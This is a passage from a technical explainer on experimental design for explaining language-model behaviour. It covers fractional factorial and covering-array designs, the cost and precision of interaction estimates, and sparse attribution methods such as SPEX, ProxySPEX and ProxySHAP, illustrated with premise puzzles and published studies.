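The two halves give similar estimates for factor 1 but not for factor 2, although the handbook describes their estimates as similar. Factor 2 has the largest positive estimate in one half and a large negative estimate in the other because factors 1 and 3 interact. The output averages 44.5 when those two factors are at the same level and 59 when they are at different levels, a difference of −14.5. One half subtracts this difference from the true effect of factor 2, giving 1.5 + 14.5 = 16, and the other adds it, giving 1.5 − 14.5 = −13.

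A half fraction is therefore reliable only if the aliased interaction is small. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* calls this the "sparsity of effects" assumption. It fails for reasoning that needs several premises at once, though it may be reasonable for a factory process. If an answer requires all five steps of a derivation, every interaction among them, from pairs to all five, has a Walsh coefficient of the same size as a single step's.

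The choice of half matters in that case too, because only one half contains the complete five-step trace. In the other, every run lacks at least one step, so every output is 0 and the model appears not to depend on any of the steps. The researcher should choose the half that includes the full input. The usual construction produces this half if each added unit's sign is the plain product of the others, with +1 for present and −1 for absent.

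### Resolution

Smaller fractions alias more effects. To test the six premises of the longer parcel puzzle in 16 runs, the researcher lists all combinations of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, then sets the sign of *e* to the product of *a*, *b* and *c*, and the sign of *f* to the product of *b*, *c* and *d*. The product of *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* is then +1 in every run. Statisticians call a group of factors with such a constant product a word of the design. This design's three words are *abce*, *bcdf* and *adef*.

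The words determine which effects are aliased. Combining *ab* with *abce* and crossing out every letter that appears twice leaves *ce*, so *ce* is an alias of *ab*. The design therefore cannot distinguish the interaction between *a* and *b* from the one between *c* and *e*.

The length of the shortest word is the design's resolution, written as a Roman numeral:

- At resolution III, main effects are aliased with pair interactions.
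- At resolution IV, main effects are clear of pair interactions, but some pair interactions are aliased with one another.
- At resolution V, main effects and pair interactions are all distinguishable, but pair interactions are aliased with interactions among three units.

The table gives the smallest designs of each kind in NIST's catalog.

| Units | Full factorial | Resolution V or higher | Resolution IV | Resolution III |
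|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| 7 | 128 | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 128 | 32 | 16 |

A resolution III design can test 31 units in 32 runs. Engineers use such designs for screening, where they want to find a few large main effects and expect the interactions to be much smaller. *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) treats the choice between complete and reduced designs as a balance between scientific aims and cost, and includes aliasing among the considerations.

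For the parcel puzzle, where either *a* and *b* or *c* and *d* are enough, the designs give these main effects:

| Premise | 64 runs | 32 runs | 16 runs | 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.375 each | 0.375 each | 0.375 each | 0.25 each |
| *d* | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| *e*, *f* | 0 | 0 | −0.125 each | −0.25 each |

With eight runs, the estimated effect of *d* is twice its true value because *d* is aliased with the interaction between *a* and *b*. The irrelevant premises *e* and *f* look as influential as *a*, *b* and *c*. With 16 runs, the four relevant premises stand out, and the contrast for *ab* is correct at 0.75. The researcher still has to decide whether *ab* or *ce* produces that contrast. The small main effect of *e* makes *ab* the better guess, but confirming it requires further runs.

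### Covering arrays

Software testers often need to check that no pair of settings, such as a particular browser with a particular printer driver, makes a program fail. They use covering arrays, which are lists of runs in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. For units that are either present or absent, every pair of units has at least one run with both, one with neither, one with only the first of the two, and one with only the second.

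Six runs are enough for the six premises.

| Premises present | Output |
|---|---|
| All six | 1 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 |
| *a*, *d*, *e* | 0 |
| *b*, *d*, *f* | 0 |
| *c*, *e*, *f* | 0 |
| None | 0 |

The number of runs in a covering array grows very slowly with the number of units. Eight runs cover every pair among 20 units, and ten runs cover all 4,950 pairs among 100 units. If a model always fails when two particular premises are both missing, at least one run will expose the failure.

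But the array does not show which pair was responsible. The third run fails without *b*, *c* and *f*, and that run alone gives no way to tell which of the three omissions mattered. Comparing averages does not help either, because premise *d* and the irrelevant premise *e* are each present in one of the two successful runs and two of the four failures, so both get an estimated effect of zero. Six runs are too few to separate six main effects and 15 pair interactions. A covering array is useful for checking in a few runs whether any pair of omissions causes a failure, and a researcher who finds one can then restore the missing premises a few at a time.

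The guarantee also requires the model to give the same answer every time it gets the same input. If a model fails only half the time when a certain pair is missing, a single run may not show the failure.

### Precision from varying everything at once

When a model's answers vary randomly between runs, a factorial design can estimate main effects more precisely than removing one unit at a time, for the same number of runs. Suppose a researcher has 64 runs to test seven units, and the output of each run has a standard deviation of σ.

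A single-removal test uses eight sets, the full input and seven with one unit missing, so each set gets eight runs. Each effect is the difference between two averages of eight, with a standard error of

√(σ²/8 + σ²/8) = 0.5σ.

A half fraction uses 64 different sets once each. Every unit is present in 32 of them and absent in the other 32, so the standard error of each main effect is

√(σ²/32 + σ²/32) = 0.25σ.

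The single-removal test would need 256 runs to match this. Giving the full input more than its equal share of the 64 runs lowers the standard error only to about 0.46σ.

Clinical researchers use factorial designs for the same reason. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a depression trial with seven treatment components. According to its sample-size calculation, the trial needs 632 participants to detect a small effect of any one component. Seven separate trials of that size would need about 4,400 in total.

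Factorial designs compare less favorably when units interact, because the two methods then measure different things. If two premises work only together, removing either one lowers the output by 1, but its main effect in a factorial is only 0.5. The factorial's smaller standard error exactly offsets this smaller effect. If three premises work only together, the main effect falls to 0.25, and the single-removal test detects each premise more easily. If two premises are redundant, removing either one alone has no effect, so repeating the test doesn't help, but each premise still has a main effect of 0.5 in the factorial.

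### The price of an interaction

Interactions are harder to estimate than main effects because each average comes from fewer runs. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, calculates both standard errors for an experiment with *N* runs. A main effect compares the averages of two halves of the data, so its standard error is 2σ/√*N*. The interaction between two factors compares the averages of four quarters, which doubles the standard error to 4σ/√*N*.

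For a model that is right half the time, σ is 0.5. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 (five percentage points) then takes 400 runs for a main effect and 1,600 for an interaction contrast.

The 16 in the post's title comes from assuming that the interaction is also half as large as the main effect. Detecting an effect half as large requires halving the standard error, which takes another four times as many runs. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. Interaction estimates that do reach statistical significance are, on average, more than three times too large.

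However, the assumption about size does not hold for all-or-nothing reasoning. According to the post, if a treatment works in one group and has no effect in the other, the interaction is twice as large as the main effect, and detecting either takes the same number of runs. Two clues that work only together fit this case, with main effects of 0.5 and a contrast of 1. Redundant clues have the same main effects and a contrast of −1.

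In the six-premise puzzle, the average contrast between *a* and *b* is 0.75, again twice the main effect of 0.375, so it takes no more runs to detect than the main effect does. The contrast between *a* and *c* is −0.25, which takes nine times as many runs to detect. Finding which premises combine in an inference can therefore take far fewer runs than finding which ones back each other up across routes.

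### Repeating runs or adding new sets

A researcher with 64 runs and seven units could also run an eight-set fraction eight times. The standard error of each main effect would again be 0.25σ, but main effects would still be mixed with pair interactions. Running 64 different sets once each gives the same precision and separates the two, so new sets are usually a better use of runs than repeats. Some repeats are still useful for measuring how much the answers vary by chance.

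Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable word each time, does not remove the need for repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which differences in how computing systems ran the model at that setting made accuracy vary between runs, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. Temperature zero can also hide uncertainty, because a model that gives one answer a probability of 51% and another 49% will look completely certain.

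Messing also measured how much repeated runs help when other models judge whether 141 responses are safe. Using three judge models and three wordings of the instructions, with one run for each combination, took nine times as many runs as the original design and lowered the standard error by 49%. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats took 120 times as many runs as the original design and lowered the standard error by only another 5%. Most of the variation came from differences between the judges, which repeating a judge's rating does not reduce. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot that crosses all the factors, to find where the variation comes from before adding more runs.

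This advice also applies to a test that averages over many questions, where a new question is often more useful than a second answer to an old one. But a researcher who wants to know how the steps of one particular trace interact has to use the runs on that trace.

The order of the runs matters too. NIST gives the example of a polishing experiment in which one setting is tested by day and another by night, so the difference in workshop temperature looks like an effect of the setting. A model update halfway through an experiment could cause the same problem. Running the sets in random order protects against it.

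### Tokens and money

Suppose a trace has 20 steps of 40 tokens each, the question and instructions add 200 tokens, and the model answers immediately. The full prompt is then 1,000 tokens, and a prompt with half the steps is 600.

Basu and Chakraborty report a cost of one to two dollars per model and task. Their film-review test used roughly 3,000 deletions, so each deletion cost less than 0.07 cents. The last column of the table uses this upper figure.

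| Test, including all the smaller removals | Runs | Tokens read | Cost per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removals | 21 | 20,200 | 1.5 cents |
| Pairs | 211 | 195,000 | 15 cents |
| Triples | 1,351 | 1.2 million | 95 cents |
| All subsets | 1,048,576 | 629 million | $730 |

The film-review traces averaged about seven steps, so a 20-step trace would probably cost a few times more, and using an expensive model would raise the cost further. Testing every pair still costs little. If answers are random, 1,600 runs for one precise contrast would cost about a dollar per trace at the same rate, or $340 for 300 questions. Letting the model continue writing after each removal would cost much more, because it might add hundreds or thousands of tokens to every run, and providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

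### Format, persona and urgency in code prompts

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, ran a full factorial on the instructions that accompany a programming problem. They varied three things:

- the output format, which was free, JSON or XML (two standard ways of structuring text);
- the persona given to the model, which was none, a generic developer or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience;
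- the urgency, which was none, a moderate request for care or an emergency with jobs at stake.

This gives 27 conditions. With 164 problems and five older OpenAI models, the experiment took 22,140 runs.

For each of the eight combinations that use all three kinds of instruction, the researchers predicted the accuracy by adding the three separate changes to the plain prompt's accuracy. They then subtracted this prediction from the actual accuracy. They left out the fifth model, o3-mini, because its separate effects were so large that the sums were meaningless.

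| Model | Average gap in points | Combinations more than 2 points below prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.6 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | −4.2 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +1.7 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.3 | 2 of 8 |

The largest gap was for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the senior persona and moderate urgency. The prediction was 85.4% and the actual accuracy was 73.2%.

Jadhav and colleagues call this gap a three-way interaction, but it also includes all the pairwise interactions. Suppose a format and an urgent tone each raise accuracy by 10 points, the two together also raise it by only 10, and the persona has no effect. The gap is then −10 points, all of it from the interaction between format and tone. To isolate a three-way interaction, the researcher also has to subtract the pairwise ones, which requires results from the conditions with exactly two instructions.

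The experiment included those conditions, and the published averages are detailed enough to work out the typical size of each part for GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the model's accuracy without a persona, averaged over the two formats and two levels of urgency.

| | No urgency | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Free format | 73.8% | 82.6% |
| JSON or XML | 80.2% | 79.0% |

The contrast is 79.0 − 80.2 − 82.6 + 73.8 = −10 points. The interactions of persona with format and of persona with urgency are each a little over +1 point on average, and the true three-way interaction averages almost exactly zero. The gap of −7.6 points therefore comes from the interaction between format and urgency, slightly offset by the other two pairwise interactions.

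The interaction also looks more like redundancy than damage. A required format or an urgent tone alone raises accuracy above the plain prompt's, and using both adds nothing further. The paper calls this degradation and equates the largest gap with about 20 additional failures per 164 problems, but that count is relative to the additive prediction. That combination led to one fewer solved problem than the plain prompt, and six of the eight combinations led to more. The generic persona on its own had the lowest accuracy of the 27 conditions, at 70.1%.

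The data support the paper's warning about testing instructions separately. Adding JSON to the plain prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 5.5 points, but averaged over all levels of persona and urgency, JSON lowered it by 2.7 points. A developer who tested JSON alone would therefore have been wrong about the direction of its average effect.

The precision of the gaps is less clear. The formula for the gap counts the plain prompt's accuracy twice, so if that accuracy is three points too low, all eight gaps fall by six points. The eight negative gaps are therefore not independent confirmations. The paper's significance tests compare only two conditions at a time, so none of them tests a gap directly. If each condition had used a separate set of problems, the standard error of one gap would be nearly 10 points. All conditions used the same problems, which should reduce this error, and resampling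 the 164 problems would show by how much.

The plain-prompt scores may also be too low. With o3-mini, accuracy was 59.8% on the plain prompt and about 88% with JSON or XML. The researchers attribute the gap to the model's hidden reasoning, but their program may have failed to find the code in some free-form replies. If that also happened with GPT-4o-mini, any instruction that made the code easier to find would look helpful, and two such instructions would look redundant when combined.

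### Instructions and examples in an arithmetic prompt

In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) tested every allowed combination of 17 optional components placed before the query "3+2=". Seven were instructions, such as "Pretend you're a math expert", and a prompt could include at most one of them. The other ten were worked examples, five correct and five wrong, each of which could be present or absent. This makes 8 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 8,192 prompts.

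They ran Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B and recorded the probability of "5" as the next token, divided by its probability when the prompt contained only the query. They then fitted a regression that adds up a separate effect for each component present. The regression explained 72% of the variance for Mistral and 76% for GPT-OSS.

The first-order variance indices of the 11 factors (the choice of instruction and the ten examples) add up to 0.72 and 0.76. The remaining 28% and 24% of the variance must come from interactions, because the researchers ran every combination and read the probability directly, which rules out sampling noise. The factors were instructions and examples, not premises the model had to combine, so interactions could easily account for a larger share in a reasoning problem.

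A good average fit can hide large errors for particular prompts. The query alone has a score of 1 by definition, but the additive formula predicts 1.6 for Mistral and 3.3 for GPT-OSS. Lauziere and colleagues interpret these numbers as estimates of the baseline, when they are in fact large errors in predicting it. Most of the 8,192 prompts contain about five examples, so the fit depends mainly on those prompts and is a poor guide to the score of a nearly empty one.

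Wrong examples lowered the score in both models. After adding interactions to the formula, the researchers kept 19 pairs of examples for Mistral and 21 for GPT-OSS. All but one pair in each model included a wrong example, but chance alone would produce a large majority because 35 of the 45 possible pairs include one. The signs of the interactions are more informative, since they tended to be positive in both models when both examples in a pair were wrong. This means that two wrong examples usually did less harm together than the sum of their separate effects.

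A positive contrast indicates a conjunction when the premises are helpful, but overlap when they are harmful. If either of two wrong examples is enough to spoil the answer, the output is 1 when neither is present and 0 otherwise, so the contrast is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1.

The overlap may also depend on the scale of measurement. If each wrong example halves the probability of "5" whether or not the other is present, the contrast is +0.25 for the score but zero for its logarithm. Repeating the regression with the logarithm of the score would show how many of the positive interactions remain, without further runs.

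The coefficients in the interaction formulas are also easy to misread because the formulas code a component as 1 when present and 0 when absent. With that coding, a component's own coefficient is its effect when the components it interacts with are absent, not its average effect. A reader's comment on *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* describes a hospital study that misread its coefficients this way. Leadership had a coefficient of about +1 and its interaction with hospital size had one of about −1, so leadership mattered only in small hospitals. The study concluded that leadership mattered everywhere, and more in small hospitals. Coding the two states as −0.5 and +0.5 avoids the problem because a component's own coefficient is then its effect averaged over the other component's states.

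A fractional design could have found the same pairs with one-eighth as many runs. At resolution V, ten examples take 128 runs instead of 1,024, so all eight choices of instruction would take 1,024 runs instead of 8,192. However, the estimate for each pair might also include some interactions among three or more examples. The regularized regression, which shrinks small effects to zero, kept 51 three-example interactions for Mistral and 70 for GPT-OSS, so a smaller design would have mixed at least some of them into its estimates for pairs.

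## Finding a few strong interactions among many units

A long document or reasoning trace can easily contain 100 units, which form about 79 million groups of five or fewer. No experiment can estimate a separate effect for each group. But if only a few dozen effects are large, a researcher can find them in a few thousand runs without knowing beforehand which groups produce them.

### The assumption of sparsity

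A response function is sparse if nearly all its Walsh coefficients (the signed sizes of the terms in the variance decomposition) are close to zero. The six-premise parcel puzzle has 16 nonzero coefficients, one for each subset of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Adding 94 irrelevant premises would raise the total number of coefficients from 64 to about 10<sup>30</sup>, but only the same 16 would be nonzero.

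Language models seem to behave similarly. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that an input usually yields between 50 and 150 interactions, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also finds that interactions are highly sparse. The first paper counts AND and OR interactions instead of Walsh coefficients. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) defines an AND interaction as one that adds its effect to the output only when every word in a group is present, and an OR interaction as one that adds its effect when at least one word in the group is present.

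A derivation that needs all ten of its steps is a single AND interaction, and a fact stated in ten places is a single OR interaction. Yet each has 1,024 nonzero Walsh coefficients, nearly all of them 1/1,024 in size. A structure that is simple to describe can therefore be very hard to find by looking for large Walsh coefficients.

Walsh coefficients are still popular because they are less sensitive to noise than AND effects. The AND effect of five units adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so its random error is about 5.7 times that of a single output. A Walsh coefficient averages over all the runs, which makes the error smaller.

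### Shapley values and interaction indices

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in output from adding that unit, taken over every possible order of adding the units. Two clues, for example, can be added in two orders.

| Order | Either clue suffices | Clues work only together |
|---|---|---|
| First clue, then second | First adds 1, second adds 0 | First adds 0, second adds 1 |
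| Second clue, then first | First adds 0, second adds 1 | First adds 1, second adds 0 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for explaining the failures of AI agents, uses Shapley values because they divide responsibility equally between two steps that cause a failure only jointly. Shapley values also divide responsibility equally when either step alone is enough to cause the failure, so an equal split doesn't show which case applies. An engineer trying to prevent the failure needs to know, because fixing one step is enough in the first case but not in the second.

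Interaction indices extend Shapley values by scoring groups of units as well as single units. Two common ones are the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap, which cover groups up to a size the researcher chooses. For two clues, both give the pair −1 when either clue is enough on its own and +1 when both are needed.

When the researcher scores only single units and pairs, the two indices differ if larger groups interact. Shapley-Taylor scores a single unit by its effect when added to an empty input, and divides the effect of each larger group equally among the pairs inside it. Faith-Shap finds the scores for single units and pairs that best reproduce the outputs, giving most weight to inputs that are nearly full or nearly empty. For the parcel puzzle, whose output is *ab* + *cd* − *abcd*, the scores are as follows:

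| Units | Shapley value | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 1/4 each | 0 | 0.2 each |
| *ab*, *cd* | | 5/6 each | 0.7 each |
| *ac*, *ad*, *bc*, *bd* | | −1/6 each | −0.3 each |
| *e*, *f* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both indices show that *a* works with *b* and partly duplicates *c*. But the usual methods require a lot of computation because they estimate a score for every group up to the chosen size. With 100 units and groups of up to three, there are 166,750 scores to estimate. *SPEX* puts the practical limit of such methods at about 20 units.

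A researcher who wants to test particular pairs can avoid this computation by averaging the ordinary four-run contrast over random contexts. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) does this for robot-control models.

### How SPEX identifies an interaction

*SPEX*, published by Kang, Butler and colleagues in February 2025, finds large Walsh coefficients without listing every group of inputs. Suppose, for example, that an input has seven premises and a model answers correctly only when given both premise 2 and premise 5. The only nonzero coefficients are those for premise 2, premise 5, the pair, and the overall average, and each is 1/4.

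**Patterned masks.** The researcher sets up three imaginary switches, A, B and C, and connects each premise to at least one of them.

| Premise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |

For each of the eight switch settings, the researcher runs the model without the premises that have an odd number of their switches on.

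**Deliberate aliasing.** Eight runs cannot separate 128 coefficients, so they give eight sums of 16 coefficients each. Premise 2 uses switch B and premise 5 uses switches A and C, so the pair's coefficient is in the same sum as that of premise 7, which uses all three. This sum is 1/4, which could make premise 7 look important. SPEX assigns switches to premises at random. If most coefficients are close to zero, many of the sums will contain just one large coefficient.

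**Shifts.** To find out which group produced the 1/4, the researcher repeats the eight runs with one premise reversed, adding it wherever it was absent and removing it wherever it was present. This changes the sign of every coefficient whose group includes that premise.

| Premise reversed | Sum |
|---|---|
| None | +1/4 |
| 2 or 5 | −1/4 |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 or 7 | +1/4 |

The sign changes only for premises 2 and 5, so the coefficient belongs to that pair.

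Reversing every premise separately takes 64 runs in total, which is still half of all combinations. SPEX uses fewer runs by reversing several premises together, and the sign then shows whether the group contains an odd or even number of them. It uses a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, to choose which premises to reverse each time. For *n* units, reversing about *t* log<sub>2</sub> *n* different sets is enough to identify a group of up to *t* units.

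The code can also correct some wrong signs, which occur when other coefficients in the same sum interfere. If premise 7 had a coefficient of 0.1 in this sum, the total would be 0.35 originally, −0.15 with premise 2 reversed and 0.15 with premise 7 reversed, so the signs would still point to premises 2 and 5. SPEX then subtracts its estimate for that pair and decodes the remainder, which points to premise 7. It also uses three separate sets of random connections, so that coefficients that share a sum in one set usually fall in different sums in another.

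The coefficients that the program finds define a surrogate function, a formula that predicts the model's output for any subset of units. The researcher can calculate Shapley values and the interaction indices from this formula without running the model again.

With *b* switches, the whole procedure takes about

3 × 2<sup>*b*</sup> × *t* × log<sub>2</sub> *n* runs.

Kang and colleagues mostly use *b* = 8 and *t* = 5, which gives about 25,500 runs for 100 units. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give a figure of roughly 20,000 in *ProxySPEX*. The actual design in *SPEX* takes 31,488 runs, because the codes come in fixed lengths and the same code is used for anything from 93 to 215 units. Using *b* = 6 reduces this to 7,872 runs, but more large coefficients collide. For up to 14 units, testing every combination takes fewer runs than using *b* = 8.

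### How well the formula predicts the model

To test the method, Kang and colleagues masked random subsets of each input and measured what share of the output's variance the formula predicted. They used three tasks:

- film reviews, which a small DistilBERT model judged as positive or negative;
- HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles;
- DROP, whose questions require counting, adding or sorting information in a passage.

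Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions in the last two, and the output was based on the probability of its original answer. The table compares SPEX with the best of three methods that score each unit separately.

| Task | Length of input | SPEX | Best without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
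| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The short HotpotQA inputs are the most relevant to reasoning. Adding up the separate effects of sentences explains only 38% of the variance there, so interactions between sentences account for most of the rest. In the arithmetic prompts of Lauziere and colleagues, which did not require the model to combine facts, interactions accounted for only about a quarter of the variance.

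SPEX is less impressive on medium-length inputs. For HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, a regression that included every group of up to three sentences scored 0.72, and SPEX scored 0.67. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that when the number of groups is manageable, a researcher can fit all of them directly. A trace of 20 or 30 steps may therefore not need a sparse search.

The results also give only limited support to the sparsity assumption. SPEX found an average of 73 coefficients in the longest HotpotQA inputs, but these left 37% of the variance unexplained. Some of that variance could come from hundreds of small coefficients that the method is not designed to find.

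### Human-marked sentences and a reversed trolley problem

In HotpotQA, human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions that each method found and calculated the average share of their sentences that annotators had marked. SPEX scored higher than two methods that cover all groups of up to three sentences, regardless of the number of runs. In one input of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. This is very unlikely to be luck, since there are 341,376 possible groups of three.

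The average score is weaker evidence than that example, because a single marked sentence earns a full score even if no other marked sentence appears with it. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the annotations are a flat set and may not be comparable with the logical combinations that SPEX finds. The annotations also describe what a reader needs, which may differ from what the model responds to.

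The case study of GPT-4o mini uses a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. When asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative four-way interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original problem, in which pulling the lever saves five people.

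This explanation is plausible, but a negative interaction means only that the four words have a combined effect that smaller groups of them don't account for. Rewording the story to avoid them would test the explanation directly. The researchers did try removing words jointly for Llama-3.2-3B, which got the same question right 11.8% of the time. SPEX had given negative scores to many words in the story's last sentence, which mentions that the reader hasn't stretched. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the risk of strain is a further reason not to pull the lever.

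### ProxySPEX and boosted trees

In May 2025, Butler and colleagues introduced ProxySPEX, which needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for the same fidelity. They showed this for film reviews and for a model that matches images with captions. The method has four steps:

1. Keep or mask each unit at random and run the model, without any special pattern.
2. Train boosted decision trees to predict the output from the units that are present.
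3. Calculate the trees' Walsh coefficients and keep the largest, usually around 200.
4. If it improves the predictions, refit these coefficients to the original runs.

A decision tree predicts an output by checking for one unit at a time. If two clues work only together, a tree can check for the first clue and predict 0 if it is missing. If it is present, the tree checks for the second clue and predicts 1 if that is also present and 0 if not. Boosting adds many such trees, training each one on the errors left by the previous ones.

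The coefficients follow from the tree by working backward. At each check, the average of the two branches gives the terms without that unit, and half their difference gives the terms with it. With *z* again +1 for a present clue and −1 for an absent one, the check for the second clue gives 1/2 + *z*<sub>2</sub>/2. The other branch of the first check is 0. Combining the two gives

1/4 + *z*<sub>1</sub>/4 + *z*<sub>2</sub>/4 + *z*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub>/4,

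which is the correct decomposition for a conjunction.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and image captions. The main text and the appendix name different Llama models for HotpotQA and DROP, so it is unclear which produced those results. With between 2 and 8 times *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* runs, where *n* is the number of units, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a regression without interactions. At the top of that range, about 5,300 runs for 100 units, removing the units ProxySPEX chose also changed the output more than removing those the regression chose. The original SPEX beat the regression on this removal test only for film reviews, because it needed more runs for the other tasks.

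The ProxySPEX paper also treated 96 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as units and ran the model on history questions with 5,000 random subsets of those heads. ProxySPEX was better than a regression without interactions at choosing which heads to keep, as measured on separate questions. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variance in deeper layers.

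### Hierarchy and exclusive-or

Boosted trees work well when interactions among larger groups of units come with effects from smaller subsets of those groups, a property that Butler and colleagues call hierarchy. A tree's first split uses the single unit that best predicts the output. If a pair matters but neither member has any effect on average, this rule doesn't favor either of them for the first split.

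The parcel puzzle is hierarchical under random masking, even though removing any one premise from the full input doesn't change the answer. Premises *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* each have a main effect across random subsets, so a tree can split on *a* first and then detect the effect of *b* when *a* is present. Any conjunction or redundancy has nonzero coefficients for all its smaller groups, although these can be too small to detect when the whole group is large.

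Exclusive-or has no such hierarchy. In the coin puzzle, the pair has a coefficient of 1/2 and each premise has a coefficient of 0. If the input also contained 98 irrelevant premises, the first check would pick a relevant one only by chance. SPEX would find the pair easily because it looks for large coefficients for groups of any size. Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees did poorly in a simulation with ten interactions of five units each and no smaller interactions.

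How often this happens in text depends on what deletion does to the input. In the conference problem of Arora and colleagues, a model will probably fail if a researcher deletes any of the three months. The output is then a three-way conjunction, which the trees can find, even though, as in an exclusive-or, any two of the months reveal nothing about the answer. Exclusive-or arises when the shortened input still makes sense but has a different answer, as in the box-swapping puzzles of Berghaus and colleagues. *SPEX* gives the example of a film review that says the acting "never fails to impress". Removing either "never" or "fails" makes the review negative, while removing both probably leaves it positive.

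To check for hierarchy in real models, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images until it explained more than 90% of the variance. For each group with a large coefficient, they calculated what share of the groups formed by removing one member also had large coefficients. The average share was above 80%.

This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the overall average always counts as hierarchical, and so does every single unit as long as the overall average is on the list. Even the coin puzzle scores 50%. The test also includes only inputs that SPEX could explain well, and neither task requires much reasoning. A more informative test would use HotpotQA and report the rate only for pairs and larger groups.

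### Inputs with half the text missing

SPEX and ProxySPEX learn from inputs with about half the units masked, and both papers measure fidelity on the same kind of input. With 100 units, 96% of random masks leave between 40 and 60 unmasked, and fewer than one in 10<sup>16</sup> leave 90 or more. The fidelity scores are therefore almost no evidence of how the model behaves when its input is nearly complete.

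A formula can explain most of the variance and still badly mispredict the effect of removing a single input. Suppose a search on the parcel puzzle keeps the seven largest coefficients: the overall average, the four relevant premises, *ab* and *cd*. Together they explain 6/7 (86%) of the variance.

| Premises removed | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1 |
| *a* | 0.81 | 1 |
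| *a* and *b* | 0.81 | 1 |
| *a* and *c* | 0.06 | 0 |

The formula predicts that removing *a* lowers the output by 0.75, but removing it changes nothing. The nine missing coefficients are only 1/16 each in magnitude, and their terms partly cancel in most subsets, but on the full input the terms are all negative and add up to −9/16.

Long inferences and heavily repeated facts are even harder to find. If an answer needs ten particular steps, only about one in 1,024 random subsets contains them all. A ProxySPEX experiment with 2,000 runs would include about two successes, which is too few to identify the ten steps. If a fact is stated in ten places, only about two of the 2,000 runs would remove every copy.

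One remedy is to keep more of the input. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) defines a version of the fidelity score in which each unit is kept with an adjustable probability, *p*, and recommends values above one half to favor realistic inputs. Another remedy is to first draw the number of units to keep, with every number equally likely, and then choose which ones. With 100 units, about 11% of the sampled subsets would keep at least 90.

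The safeguard that takes the least compute is to test the results directly. After the search, the researcher can remove each of the ten strongest groups from the full input, which takes only ten more runs. The removal tests in both papers similarly start from the complete input and remove the units that the formula ranks as most influential together. Those tests show that the methods find influential units, but they don't show that the formula predicts the size of the change.

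### ProxySHAP

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX. It also trains boosted trees on masked inputs, but it normally samples every subset size with equal probability and calculates interaction indices directly from the trees. When the trees are deep, this direct calculation is much faster than going through Walsh coefficients. Across 54 datasets of tabular, image, text and other data, ProxySHAP estimated the indices more accurately than ProxySPEX, often by a wide margin.

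Trees never match the model perfectly, so ProxySHAP can add a correction based on their errors. The correction helps with single units and, in smaller inputs, with pairs, but its random error grows quickly with group size. For groups of up to *k* units, Thies and colleagues recommend it when *n*, the number of units in the input, is below 30 or when the number of runs is far above *n*<sup>*k*−1</sup>. For groups of up to three among 100 units, that means far more than 10,000 runs.

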